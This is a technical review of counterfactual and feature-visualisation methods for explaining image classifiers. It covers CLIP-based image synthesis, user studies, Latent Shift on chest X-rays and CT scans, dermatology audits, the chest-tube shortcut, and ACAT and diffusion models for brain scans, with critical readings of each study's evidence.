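Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all of this by eye, on one layer of one model, and tuned the penalties the same way. For one feature, weak penalties gave a muddy texture like a crowd, and stronger ones gave cables. They preferred the cables partly because cables also appear in the training images that excite the feature. That choice may well be right, but because the match helped decide it, the match can't also count as independent confirmation.

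### Natural-looking pictures without a generator

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, returned to pixels and obtained natural-looking pictures without any generator. They used CLIP, a model that gives images and captions embeddings in a shared space, and searched for an image whose embedding pointed in the same direction as a caption's. Instead of storing the image as one grid of pixels, they built it from a sum of grids, from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224:

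image = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all the grids, each enlarged to 224 by 224)

The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search changes all the grids at once.

This suppresses noise because each grid cell's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the pixels it controls. If the 8 by 8 grid is enlarged in plain blocks, each cell controls 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The cell changes a lot when all 784 pixels should get brighter, but hardly changes when their gradients form a checkerboard and cancel out. This is the factor J Jᵀ again, in a form that Fort and Whitaker designed by hand rather than trained. It has the same side effect of making broad changes grow faster than fine ones, even if the network is equally sensitive to both.

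The method also needs random shifts and added pixel noise, and takes 100 steps, or a few seconds on one graphics processor. A method can evidently produce realistic pictures without a model trained to generate images, but it needs some built-in bias toward the kind of structure that photographs have.

CLIP responds to written words, so the search tends to produce pictures with the caption written in them. One of Fort and Whitaker's adjustments discouraged this by steering away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". The adjustment makes the pictures look better, but it would be a mistake when inspecting what CLIP has learned, because it hides something CLIP responds to.

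They also started from a real photograph and adjusted it to better match captions, which added snow or put a volcano in the background but kept the layout. The method is similar to gradient perturbation, but uses the stack of grids in place of a decoder. The paper shows a few examples and does not measure how far each picture moved from the original.

### A maximum compared with a small push

Suppose a unit responds to the length m of a dog's muzzle, and its activation is

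a(m) = max(0, 4 − (m − 2)²)

The unit outputs zero when the length m is below 0 or above 4, and responds most when m is 2. For a photograph with m = −1 the gradient is zero, so a small push changes nothing and reveals nothing about the unit. A search that starts between 0 and 4 finds the maximum at 2 and shows what the unit detects. This is the best reason to search for a maximum, because many units output zero on any given photograph.

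If the unit is active in two photographs, one with m = 1 and the other with m = 3, a small push lengthens the muzzle in the first and shortens it in the second. The maximum is the same for both, so you can't tell from it alone which change raises the activation in either photograph. You also can't tell how selective the unit is. If (m − 2)² is replaced with 100(m − 2)², the maximum stays at 2 with the same activation, but the unit now responds only to lengths between 1.8 and 2.2, and the slope at m = 1 drops from 2 to zero.

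Pushing from a real photograph also keeps the rest of the image in place, so it could show whether more grass raises that photograph's "lawn mower" score, whereas an image generated from scratch shows the mower and grass together. But if the mower already makes the photograph's score high, the push may reveal little about mowers.

### Do the pictures help people?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether maximally exciting images help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly excited a channel of GoogLeNet; the other excited it very little. As a guide, they saw nine images that excited the channel most and nine that excited it least. These were either synthetic images, made by the method of *Feature Visualization*,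 or photographs from ImageNet.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic guides and 92% with natural ones. Without guides, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Natural guides also made people more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% for synthetic guides and 91% for natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations gave no significant advantage over random ones.

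One objection is that the test favours natural guides, because the photographs to be judged are also natural and extreme. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people want explanations of how networks treat natural images. But a participant can pass the test by matching backgrounds or colours without knowing which part of the photograph excites the channel. The test also provides little information about photographs with middling activations.

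*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found the same advantage for natural images in a much larger study, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Natural guides were more helpful than synthetic ones for every network that had both. Training one network to resist adversarial examples improved its synthetic images, but natural ones remained far more helpful. Participants scored around 80% with natural guides, and their performance fell sharply when the photographs to be judged were less extreme. The paper also cites Geirhos and colleagues (2023), who showed that feature visualisations can mislead.

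None of these synthetic images came from a generator's latent space. More lifelike images might be easier to use, but these experiments can't show whether they are.

A better argument for synthetic images than ease of use is that they may isolate the feature that excites a unit, whereas a photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and a collar together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), with an experiment closer to making a small change to an input. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.

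People who had seen synthetic images of what excites the unit were right 67% of the time. Those shown natural photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch scored between 66% and 67%, and those given no guide scored 60%. The task was hard partly because some patches barely changed the activation, and scores tended to rise with the size of the change. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants. A simple rule, choosing the copy whose patch hid less of the main object, was right about 63% of the time.

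## Chest X-rays: one gradient step through an autoencoder

Cohen and colleagues designed Latent Shift, their one-step version of gradient perturbation, for radiologists who have to decide whether to believe a diagnostic classifier's prediction about one patient. Earlier methods that exaggerated a disease on an X-ray used GANs, which are difficult to train, and researchers had to train the generator and the classifier together. Latent Shift avoids both problems and works with existing classifiers.

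### One direction, many step sizes

The autoencoder encodes a chest X-ray as 4,608 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Cohen and colleagues trained it on four large X-ray datasets, separately from the classifiers, and then inspected three published classifiers. XRV-all was trained on seven datasets and XRV-mimic_ch on one. The third, from the JF Healthcare group, had once ranked first in a public competition.

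The method computes the gradient of one output, such as the probability of an enlarged heart, only once per X-ray. It then shifts the embedding along this gradient by different amounts and decodes each shifted embedding. The decoded images, shown in order, make a short animation in which the heart shrinks or grows. The method can also condense the animation into a heat map that shows each pixel's largest difference from the unshifted reconstruction.

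If λ is too small, the images hardly differ, and if it is too large, they become distorted. Cohen and colleagues set the range by the classifier's response: the prediction should fall by 30% at one end of the animation and rise by 5% at the other. To find the lower end, a search starts at zero, lowers λ by 10 at a time and runs the classifier on each decoded image. It stops if the prediction begins to rise again, a sign that the slope at the starting point no longer describes the function. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix sets the limit at a fall of 0.5 instead of 30%, so the exact range of the published animations is uncertain.)

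For some images, no λ brings the prediction low, as *ACAT* (2023) found with scans of lesions. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), which builds on Latent Shift, warns that the image is not always reasonable even when the prediction falls just below the classifier's threshold of 0.5.

The range is lopsided because Cohen and colleagues found the animations clearest when the sign of disease disappeared, whereas earlier work had exaggerated it. Their conference poster describes only the downward half, from −30% to 0%. They don't explain why removal is clearer, but there are two likely reasons. An X-ray with a high prediction already contains whatever raised it, so the decoder only has to remove that, while for an upward step it has to generate more. An upward step also soon reaches outputs that few ordinary X-rays produce, which is how the search in the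 earlier example ended with a dog covered in whorls. However, removal works only when the classifier has found something. If it has missed a tumour, an investigator still has to move upwards to see what would have triggered a detection.

### How long the embedding should be

Cohen and colleagues tried autoencoders with embeddings of different lengths on X-rays of enlarged hearts. With a long embedding, the gradient step produced scattered spots around the heart but no clear change in its size. With a shorter one, the heart visibly grew and shrank. When the embedding was too short, the decoder lost small structures such as the ribs. They settled on a length of 4,608, about an eleventh of the 50,176 pixel values in a 224 by 224 X-ray.

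The factor J Jᵀ explains the spots. A decoder with a long embedding can produce many fine changes, so it filters out less of the pixel gradient, and the result is closer to an adversarial example. A short embedding has room only for features that matter a lot to the reconstruction, such as heart size.

Cohen and colleagues compared the heat maps with boxes that experts had drawn around the heart. Longer embeddings gave more overlap, even though their animations were worse. This trend may be weak, because the researchers write in the caption to an appendix plot of ten X-rays that there was no strong one. Spots scattered inside the box count as overlap even if the heart stays the same size. Overlap also fell late in training, while the reconstructions were still improving.

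Cohen and colleagues chose the embedding length by eye and acknowledge that they tuned it to the diseases they studied. This makes the animations easier to read but weaker as evidence, because a decoder that draws hearts readily can exaggerate their importance, as the imaginary X-ray decoder did with brightness.

The chosen autoencoder loses details that the classifiers use. Cohen and colleagues ran the classifiers on 500 X-rays for each finding, then on their unshifted reconstructions. Predictions fell by an average of 0.12 for X-rays with the disease and 0.04 for those without it. The largest fall was in JF Healthcare's predictions of effusion (fluid around the lungs), which dropped from an average of 0.54 to 0.32. The animations start from the reconstruction, so they cannot show whatever lost detail caused that drop.

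Other medical autoencoders also lose detail. In *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes*, Julian, Dou and colleagues (2026) compressed retinal scans into 256 numbers and found that the reconstructions kept the anatomy but smoothed away the speckle. Speckle is mostly noise to a doctor, but a classifier may have learned to use it.

### Overlap with experts' outlines

To compare Latent Shift with older heat maps, Cohen and colleagues used outlines or boxes that experts had drawn around six kinds of abnormality. They kept only the strongest pixels in each heat map, as many as the expert's outline contained. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the number of pixels in both the reduced map and the outline, divided by the number in at least one of them.

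The table gives the results for XRV-all, with each overlap averaged over 80 X-rays. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Finding | AUC | Overlap, Latent Shift | Overlap, best of three older heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Effusion | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
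| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The other two classifiers do not predict every finding, which leaves 14 combinations of finding and classifier. Latent Shift had the highest average overlap in six. Most of the differences were much smaller than the variation between X-rays, so this test gives little reason to prefer either kind of map.

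Because the map and the outline have the same number of pixels, a score of s means that the map covers a fraction 2s/(1 + s) of the outline. This is about half for the enlarged heart and about 4% for pneumothorax. Pixels picked at random would do as well on pneumothorax if the outlines filled 4% of the image. Yet XRV-all ranks a pneumothorax above a healthy chest 78% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which we can't distinguish using the overlap scores: the classifier may rely on a spurious feature, it may rely on another disease that occurs alongside pneumothorax, or the outlines may be wrong.

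A correct explanation can also get a low score. If the radius of a round heart shrinks by 10%, only the outer 19% of its area changes, but the expert's box contains the whole heart. One radiologist in the study described below noticed that the method often marked the edges of an abnormality rather than the abnormality itself.

### Randomising the classifier layer by layer

Some heat maps look convincing but hardly depend on what the network has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced cascading randomisation in 2018 to test for this. The tester replaces the parameters of the classifier's last layer with random numbers, recomputes the heat map and measures how well the ranking of its pixels still matches the original. The tester then randomises the next layer back as well, and continues to the first layer, comparing the maps each time. If the original map depends on what the classifier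 learned, the new maps should soon stop resembling it.

Cohen and colleagues ran the test on 40 X-rays. The Latent Shift maps were the fastest to lose their resemblance to the originals. Guided Backprop, an older method that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, gave much the same map even after a large part of the classifier was random.

This is good evidence that the decoder does not produce the same change for every classifier, but weaker evidence that the change is correct, since a map can depend on the classifier and still be biased by the decoder.

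### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

In Cohen and colleagues' reader study, two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, judged 240 X-rays on which XRV-all had predicted one of the six findings. Half of the predictions were false positives, meaning that the X-ray was labeled negative for the disease. The paper gives the radiologists' initials, and one set matches those of a co-author, Evan Zucker.

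The radiologists saw every X-ray twice, once with the three older heat maps and once with the Latent Shift animation and heat map. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the prediction and whether the model was using the correct feature.

With Latent Shift, confidence in the true positives rose by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). Cohen and colleagues had expected confidence in the false positives to fall, but it rose by 0.04 points, a change that is within chance (p = 0.57). They worry that such explanations could make doctors overconfident in a model's predictions, although they note that some of the labels may have been wrong.

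It is tempting to read the two p-values as showing that Latent Shift helps radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones. For that, the difference between the two rises has to be larger than chance would produce. The difference is 0.11 points. The individual ratings changed by widely varying amounts, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 1.06, and each group had 240 pairs of ratings (120 X-rays and two readers). The standard error of the difference is therefore about

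√(0.95²/240 + 1.06²/240) ≈ 0.09

so the observed difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The study shows a small rise in confidence where the classifier was right. It doesn't show that the rise was smaller where the classifier was wrong.

Even a faithful animation may not expose a false positive. Suppose a healthy patient's heart looks large because of how the patient was positioned, and the classifier reports an enlarged heart. The animation will show the heart shrinking as the prediction falls. This accurately shows what the classifier responds to, but it gives a radiologist no reason to doubt the prediction. An animation can give such a reason only when the classifier responds to something medically irrelevant that the decoder can draw.

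Both radiologists preferred Latent Shift to the older maps, and one found it more intuitive. That reader also reported that the explanation missed some large masses that the model had correctly predicted, and that it marked the opposite lung on other X-rays. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the models generally use the correct features. The ratings support this for most of the findings, but they are the impressions of two people who knew which method they were looking at.

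### The chest tube

Pneumothorax was the exception. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, so a tube on an X-ray is a strong hint that someone has already diagnosed the condition. One radiologist was sure that the model "sometimes predicts pneumothorax just because there is a chest tube". Relying on the tube would raise the classifier's AUC but make its predictions least reliable for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

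Cohen and colleagues think the suspicion fits the very low overlap scores. They suggest that at 224 by 224 pixels the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung is too small for the classifier to see. But the suspicion came from a radiologist viewing an animation, and the study did not test it. Nobody removed the tube from an X-ray and measured the prediction again, or compared patients with and without tubes who had the same diagnosis.

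*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) makes the second comparison for MedCLIP, another model of chest X-rays, by attaching small classifiers to its successive layers. In the later layers, confidence in a pneumothorax reached 0.35 to 0.41 when the patient had one, with or without a drain. When the patient had none, confidence stayed below 0.25, but it was higher with a visible drain than without one. The drain therefore seems to raise this model's confidence, though less than the disease does.

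Researchers now also build the shortcut into training sets on purpose, to test methods for removing it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases show a drain. One of its sources is the SIIM-ACR collection, from which Cohen and colleagues took their pneumothorax outlines. Some of those X-rays now have labels for drains, so researchers could test XRV-all for the shortcut directly.

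*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* offers a different check. An investigator shifts an image to lower one classifier's prediction, then runs other classifiers on the shifted image to see whether their predictions change too. If an image shifted to lower the pneumothorax prediction also lowered the output of a chest-tube detector, the two classifiers would probably share a feature. This inference could be wrong, though. The decoder may fade the tube whenever it re-expands the lung, only because chest tubes and collapsed lungs often appeared together in its training images.

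### Latent Shift on CT scans

Four years later, the method's first author and two co-authors adapted it to CT scans in *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2025). A CT scan consists of many image slices through the body. The autoencoder handles one slice at a time, and the classifier receives the reassembled scan. Computing the gradient for a whole scan would take too much memory, so the method changes only a block of about ten slices.

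Their first experiment had a known answer, which the chest X-ray study lacked. They took a network that marks lung tissue and used the total amount marked as the output. Moving the embedding to lower this output should make the lungs smaller, and it did until the output stopped falling. They think the autoencoder probably can't represent lungs any smaller.

The second experiment used a classifier for pleural effusion. Its average prediction was 0.24 for 77 scans with the condition and 0.05 for 322 scans without it. After the shift, the average for the 77 scans fell to 0.15, about halfway to the average for the scans without the condition. The paper shows one scan in which the bright region of fluid shrank, and presents this as evidence that the classifier uses the right feature.

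The fall in the average does little to identify that feature, since the search was designed to lower the prediction. Part of the fall may come from decoding rather than the shift. The 0.24 appears to be the prediction for the original scans, while the 0.15 is for decoded ones, and in the X-ray study decoding alone lowered the predictions for diseased patients by 0.12. Predictions also fell when the method altered scans without effusion, which would fit this explanation. Comparing the shifted scans with unshifted reconstructions would show how much of the fall comes from the shift. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari had no doctors evaluate the pictures, and they acknowledge that the autoencoder may tie the relevant features to unrelated ones.

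### Dermatologists as interpreters

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) is a larger audit that dealt with several of these problems. It examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, two of them from smartphone apps. The team trained a generator against each classifier to alter any photograph until the classifier gave a requested output, rather than following a gradient separately for each image. This is less convenient than Latent Shift, because each generator took between a week and a month to train.

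They made two altered versions of every photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant, and compared these with each other. If the generator blurs hair or shifts colours in every image, both versions have the same flaw, so it doesn't show up as a difference between them. They also changed the training so that it didn't reward the generator for alterations that leave the classifier's output unchanged.

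Two dermatologists then examined the pairs without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They first described the differences in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a list to use with later pairs. The analysis covered 100 photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifier for examining skin) and 92 taken with ordinary cameras.

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. The background skin mattered too. For some classifiers, hair, brown spots, skin texture and an overall pink tint changed between the two versions, though not always in the same direction. In *More than skin deep* (2024), an article on the audit from the university's Allen School, DeGrave points out that pinkness may simply reflect the lighting or the camera's colour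 balance.

In the most convincing part of the audit, DeGrave and colleagues used no generator. They shifted the colours of 20,260 real photographs by a formula and ran the classifiers again. One classifier, DeepDerm, rated pinker photographs as more benign, and another, Scanoma, rated them as more malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. This shows that the classifiers respond to tint in real photographs, not only in generated images. The researchers could test only colour this way, because no formula adds an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else.

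The colour experiment also showed that how often a feature appears in the pictures is a poor guide to how strongly it affects a classifier's output. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for a classifier modelled on a competition winner, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed most when the colour shifted. A feature's frequency depends on the generator and on what dermatologists notice, as well as on the classifier. The pictures also could not separate causes that look alike. Darker background skin often accompanied a malignant prediction, so the classifiers may be responding to skin tone, lighting or both.

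Generated chest X-rays can also predict how a classifier will perform on real patients. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) alters X-rays to look as if they came from a different scanner or a patient of the other sex, measures how the classifier's performance changes, and compares this with real images from those groups. The generated images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every scanner comparison and in 83% of the comparisons by sex. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses generated X-rays to detect a shortcut in a classifier and reduce it. In both papers the investigators decide in advance what to change, so the images can confirm a suspected shortcut, such as a chest tube, but won't reveal one that nobody suspected.

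### Classifiers whose answer is known

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked whether an audit of this kind finds the right feature when that feature is known. Their diffusion model has a setting for each of seven features that dermatologists look for. They changed one from 0 to 1, kept the other settings fixed, and recorded the change in a classifier's output. As controls, they trained classifiers to detect just one feature each.

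The first set of controls failed because the controls themselves were flawed. One of these classifiers was supposed to detect a blue-white veil over the lesion, but hardly any training images had one. The images with the highest veil scores differed from those with the lowest mainly in other ways, such as their blood vessels, so the classifier learned those differences instead. Rahman and colleagues then chose training images in pairs that differed in the target feature and were closely matched on the other six. The audit found the correct feature for all 16 of the new controls, which covered four features, and for all 12 controls in a second set, whose labels came from a different model.

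They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, from which the classifiers could learn nothing about melanoma. Yet 13% of the tests on these classifiers gave a significant positive response, and 11 of the 18 responded most to the pigmentation dial. That a melanoma classifier responds most to pigmentation is therefore weak evidence by itself. The size of the response is more informative. In the real melanoma classifiers it was about four times the average for the shuffled ones, after adjusting for differences in the scale of their outputs. This supports DeGrave and colleagues' finding, although the pigmentation dial also changed the colour and the veil.

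Latent Shift has not had a test like this on chest X-rays. Cascading randomisation is no substitute, because randomising the weights of a classifier trained on shuffled labels would probably change its heat maps too.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to the whole approach because it explains one black box with another. Their alternative needs no second network. To find out what would make a classifier detect a tumour in a brain scan, it looks up the most similar scan already classified as positive and finds a smallest set of pixels sufficient for that classification. It then moves the pixel values in a small patch of the first scan step by step towards the values in that set, and enlarges the patch if the classification does not change.

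Kelly and colleagues tried this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin, and report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from generative methods. But without a decoder, nothing keeps the patch looking like tissue. They accept this because a classifier that predicts a tumour from a meaningless patch has a fault worth finding. Such a patch is also much like an adversarial example, which can fool most classifiers whether or not they use the right features on ordinary scans.

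## Brain scans: when one step stalls and many steps wander

Latent Shift computes a single gradient and tries steps of different lengths along it. *ACAT*, by a team led from the University of Edinburgh, reports that for some brain scans no step is long enough to change the classifier's prediction. The team wanted maps of stroke damage so that a second classifier could focus on the damaged areas, which raised accuracy on brain scans from 71.4% to 72.6%. To make each map, they moved a scan's embedding until the first classifier no longer detected a lesion, decoded the result and compared it with the original scan.

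The scans came from the Third International Stroke Trial, which collected scans, mostly CT, from 3,035 patients. On CT, tissue damaged by a blocked artery looks slightly darker than healthy tissue.

### One gradient, one straight line

Latent Shift uses the same gradient g throughout, so every point z + λg it tries lies on one straight line through latent space. The output stops falling where the gradient at the new point is perpendicular to that line. The gradient there is usually not zero, so a step in a new direction would lower the output further.

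Suppose we minimize the function a² + 10b², starting from a = 10 and b = 1, where its value is 110 and its gradient is (20, 20). Moving along the line lowers both numbers equally, so b passes zero while a is still far from it. The lowest value on the line is 73.6, at about (8.2, −0.8). No λ gives a lower value, although the function is zero at (0, 0). The gradient at the new point is about (16.4, −16.4). Following it lowers the value to 49.3, and after 20 such steps the value is below 0.04.

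A stall on the line is therefore not necessarily a local optimum of the whole latent space. Repeated steps can get past it, though they can still end in a real local optimum. A single long step, however, can jump over a ridge that small steps cannot cross.

### Paying for distance

*ACAT* takes repeated steps and penalises distance from the starting point. It minimises

−log p(D(z)) + α‖z − E(x)‖₁

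where p is the classifier's probability for the target answer (here "no lesion"), D is the decoder and E(x) is the embedding of the original scan. The first term is the classification loss, which is zero when the classifier is certain of the target answer. The second is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute amounts by which the numbers in the embedding have moved. The team set α to 100 and took 20 steps.

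An L1 penalty pulls each number back with the same strength however far it has moved, so a number moves only if moving it lowers the classification loss at a rate greater than α. Suppose α is 1. If moving one number lowers the loss at a rate of 3 and moving another lowers it at a rate of 0.5, the first moves until its rate drops to 1 and the second stays where it is. Raising α gives a picture with fewer changes, which is easier to read but leaves out features the classifier relies on only weakly. If α is too high, the classifier's answer never changes.

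The penalty rules out long detours, but a short path can still be fortuitous. In the earlier tinted-dog example, an L1 penalty would put the whole change into the tint, which has the steepest slope, and leave the muzzle unchanged.

The value 100 means little outside this system, because the penalty depends on the units and length of the embedding. With the step size of 1 used for the runs described below, applying an α of 100 exactly as the formula is written would send any number that had moved far past its starting point in the other direction, and the search could never settle. The team's code presumably averages the distance over the embedding instead of summing it.

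### Two stroke scans

An appendix compares the two kinds of search on two scans for which the classifier's predicted probability of a lesion was close to 1. For the single step, the team started with a λ of 0.00001 and doubled it at each attempt. Then, on the first scan only, they tried repeated steps without the penalty, using five step sizes.

| Search | Scans | Probability of a lesion | Decoded image |
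|---|---|---|---|
| One step, λ doubled each time | 2 | Never below 0.51 and 0.46 | Not shown |
| Repeated steps with the penalty | 2 | Below 0.2 within 20 updates, then towards 0 | One shown, at 0.08; the changes largely overlap the lesion |
| Repeated steps, no penalty, sizes 10 and 3 (and partly 1) | 1 | Low, but unstable and later rising | Very different from the scan, not meaningful |
| Repeated steps, no penalty, sizes 0.1 and 0.01 | 1 | Never low | Very different from the scan, not meaningful |

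The single step's failure on the stroke scans is probably real. Cohen and colleagues mainly blamed their autoencoder when the lung-shrinking experiment stalled, but that explanation doesn't work here, because repeated steps brought the probability close to zero on the same two scans.

The team doesn't say how often this happens. They picked these scans to illustrate the failure of a rival method, which they write occurred "in several cases". Doubling λ leaves wide gaps between the values tested, so the lowest prediction on each line may be lower than the figures suggest. Latent Shift's designers aimed for a 30% fall in the prediction, not a value close to zero. The predictions for both scans fell much further than that, and 0.46 is already on the "no lesion" side of 0.5.

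The autoencoder may also have put Latent Shift at a disadvantage. *ACAT* describes the autoencoder as having "no bottleneck", which could refer only to the type of layer. But it could also mean that the embedding is not much shorter than the image, and Latent Shift works poorly with long embeddings.

The unpenalised runs with large steps look like a fortuitous path, because the probability fell but the images showed nothing about strokes. Confirming this would require checking whether the features that changed also vary among ordinary scans, which nobody did. The search may have reached embeddings that the decoder was never trained on. The runs with the smallest steps did even worse, since they lost the resemblance to the original scan without lowering the probability much.

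The missing penalty may not have caused all of this. The appendix gives the unpenalised step sizes as negative numbers, which suggests that these runs followed the gradient of the lesion probability itself, as Latent Shift does, while the penalised runs followed the gradient of a logarithm. When the probability of a lesion is 0.99, the probability's gradient is a hundredth as long as the logarithm's. If the classifier's raw score has a steady slope, the probability's gradient is about 25 times as long at 0.5 as at 0.99. A step size that barely moves the embedding at the start could therefore overshoot badly near 0.5. Setting α to zero and leaving everything else unchanged would have been a cleaner test.

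### Stopping early instead

Latent-CF, which Balasubramanian and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, has no distance penalty. Its loss measures only how far the classifier's output is from a target, normally 0.5, and the search ends once the output is within a set tolerance of that target. The image stays fairly close to the original because the search stops at the boundary between the two answers.

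This rule might have produced more sensible images in some of the unpenalised stroke runs. The images in the appendix come from the step at which each run reached its lowest probability, well past the point where Latent-CF would have stopped. But an image at 0.5 is on the classifier's decision boundary, so it may show a lesion only half removed. The rule also needs a cap on the number of steps, or a run that never reaches the target would never stop.

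Even a short path can make changes that don't help. Balasubramanian and colleagues also applied Latent-CF to loan applications, each described by six numbers. For one applicant, it lowered the predicted probability of default from 94.6% to 48.5% by raising the credit score from 589 to 656 and cutting the loan from $22,000 to $12,600. But it also raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%. Gradient searches run directly on the six numbers usually lowered the rate, so the classifier apparently treats a high rate as a sign of risk. The increase probably came from the autoencoder, which changes several numbers together.

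Kelly and colleagues' method for brain scans uses no decoder and sets a hard limit on distance. If no change within that limit alters the classification, the search returns nothing, so the failure is at least obvious.

### What the landscape looks like

An embedding with thousands of numbers can't be plotted directly, so Macfarlane and Bonnet trained a version of their puzzle-solving network whose embedding has only two. In their plot, the height at each point is the likelihood that the decoder produces the correct grid of coloured squares. Only a small part of the plane gives a high likelihood. The rest divides into basins of attraction, regions where small uphill steps all lead to the same peak. Some basins lead to a correct solution, while in others the likelihood levels off with the puzzle still unsolved.

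They also counted how many puzzles a larger version solved after different numbers of steps. When trained without search, it solved 3.6% of the puzzles after one step, 52.5% after 20 and 67.5% after 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Latent Shift, which tries many lengths for its one step, whereas the puzzle solver used a fixed step size. When trained with a single search step, the network solved 44.6% after one step and 99.5% after 100. The landscape evidently depends on how the decoder was trained. An autoencoder for brain scans normally learns only to reconstruct them, which does nothing to make its latent space easy to search.

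A search meant to explain a particular brain scan has to start at or near that scan's embedding. Two scans of similar strokes may lie in different basins, so a search that works on one can fail on the other.

### Do the maps find the lesion?

*ACAT* includes a larger test of the maps, which checks whether the highest-valued pixel for each scan showing a stroke lies in the correct one of six brain regions, each supplied by a different artery. The classifier had never received the strokes' locations.

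| Map | Brightest pixel in the correct region | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps with the penalty | 65.05% | 2.03 |
| Plain pixel gradient | 61.29% | 2.06 |
| Latent Shift | 58.39% | 2.00 |
| Grad-CAM, a heat map from the last convolutional layer | 11.67% | 1.28 |

The lead over Latent Shift is 6.7 points, or about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. The lead over the best competitor, the plain pixel gradient, is only about 1.3 standard errors. The pixel gradient uses no decoder, and following it often produces adversarial examples. Evidently, a gradient map can highlight the right region even if changing the image along the same gradient would produce a useless picture.

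The team also measured how much the maps overlapped with areas marked by experts, using 50 lung scans because the stroke scans have no such markings. The overlap score, calculated as in the chest X-ray study, was 0.520 for repeated steps with the penalty, 0.514 without it, 0.512 for Latent Shift and 0.502 for the pixel gradient. On these scans, the maps made without the penalty scored no worse than Latent Shift's.

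These scores are hard to reconcile with the Dice score the paper also reports, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two areas. For any single scan, an overlap of 0.52 implies a Dice score of 0.68, but the reported figure is 0.537. Most likely, each score averages the result for the diseased area with the result for the background, where nearly all the pixels agree. If so, the overlap with the diseased area was only about 0.04 with the penalty, 0.03 without it and 0.02 for Latent Shift.

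### Diffusion models for brain images

Fontanella, first author on *ACAT*, soon switched to a different kind of decoder. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Generation and Anomaly Detection in Brain Images*, Fontanella, Mair and colleagues (2023) concede that the earlier method finds where a scan should change but not how. In their example from the stroke trial, the lesion is still visible in the altered image. The penalised search can therefore change the classifier's prediction without producing a healthy-looking brain, which makes its result uncomfortably close to an adversarial example.

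The new method, Dif-fuse, masks the 10% of pixels with the highest values in the old map. It adds noise to the scan for 500 steps, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained only on healthy scans. Inside the mask, the removal is partly random, and the model fills in healthy tissue. Outside the mask, the removal is deterministic and restores the original anatomy. Dif-fuse blends the two results at every step because pasting them together at the end leaves a visible seam.

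On MRI scans of brain tumours, the Dice score for overlap with experts' outlines rose from 0.591 for the old maps to 0.699. The images made from stroke scans were also closer to real healthy ones on a standard measure of realism. But the classifier influences only the mask. The diffusion model fills it in based on the surrounding tissue, so the picture shows what a healthy brain might look like there, not which features of the lesion the classifier detected.

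Fontanella and colleagues kept the classifier out of the later steps because a classifier that guides a diffusion model normally has to work on noisy images, and a little noise can erase the small details that distinguish a diseased scan. A version guided by such a classifier scored 0.650 on the tumour scans.

Some later work on brain images has little to do with explaining a classifier. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) turns MRI scans of stroke patients into healthy versions and tests whether the lesion disappears and the surrounding anatomy survives. These tests suit a tool that restores healthy anatomy, but an image could pass both without revealing anything about what a classifier had learned.

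*Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) uses a simpler, linear classifier to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, based on embeddings of their MRI scans. The method moves an embedding along the classifier's weights and decodes it at several distances. The search cannot stall because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. The decoded scans change smoothly, but moving too far can still produce an extreme output.

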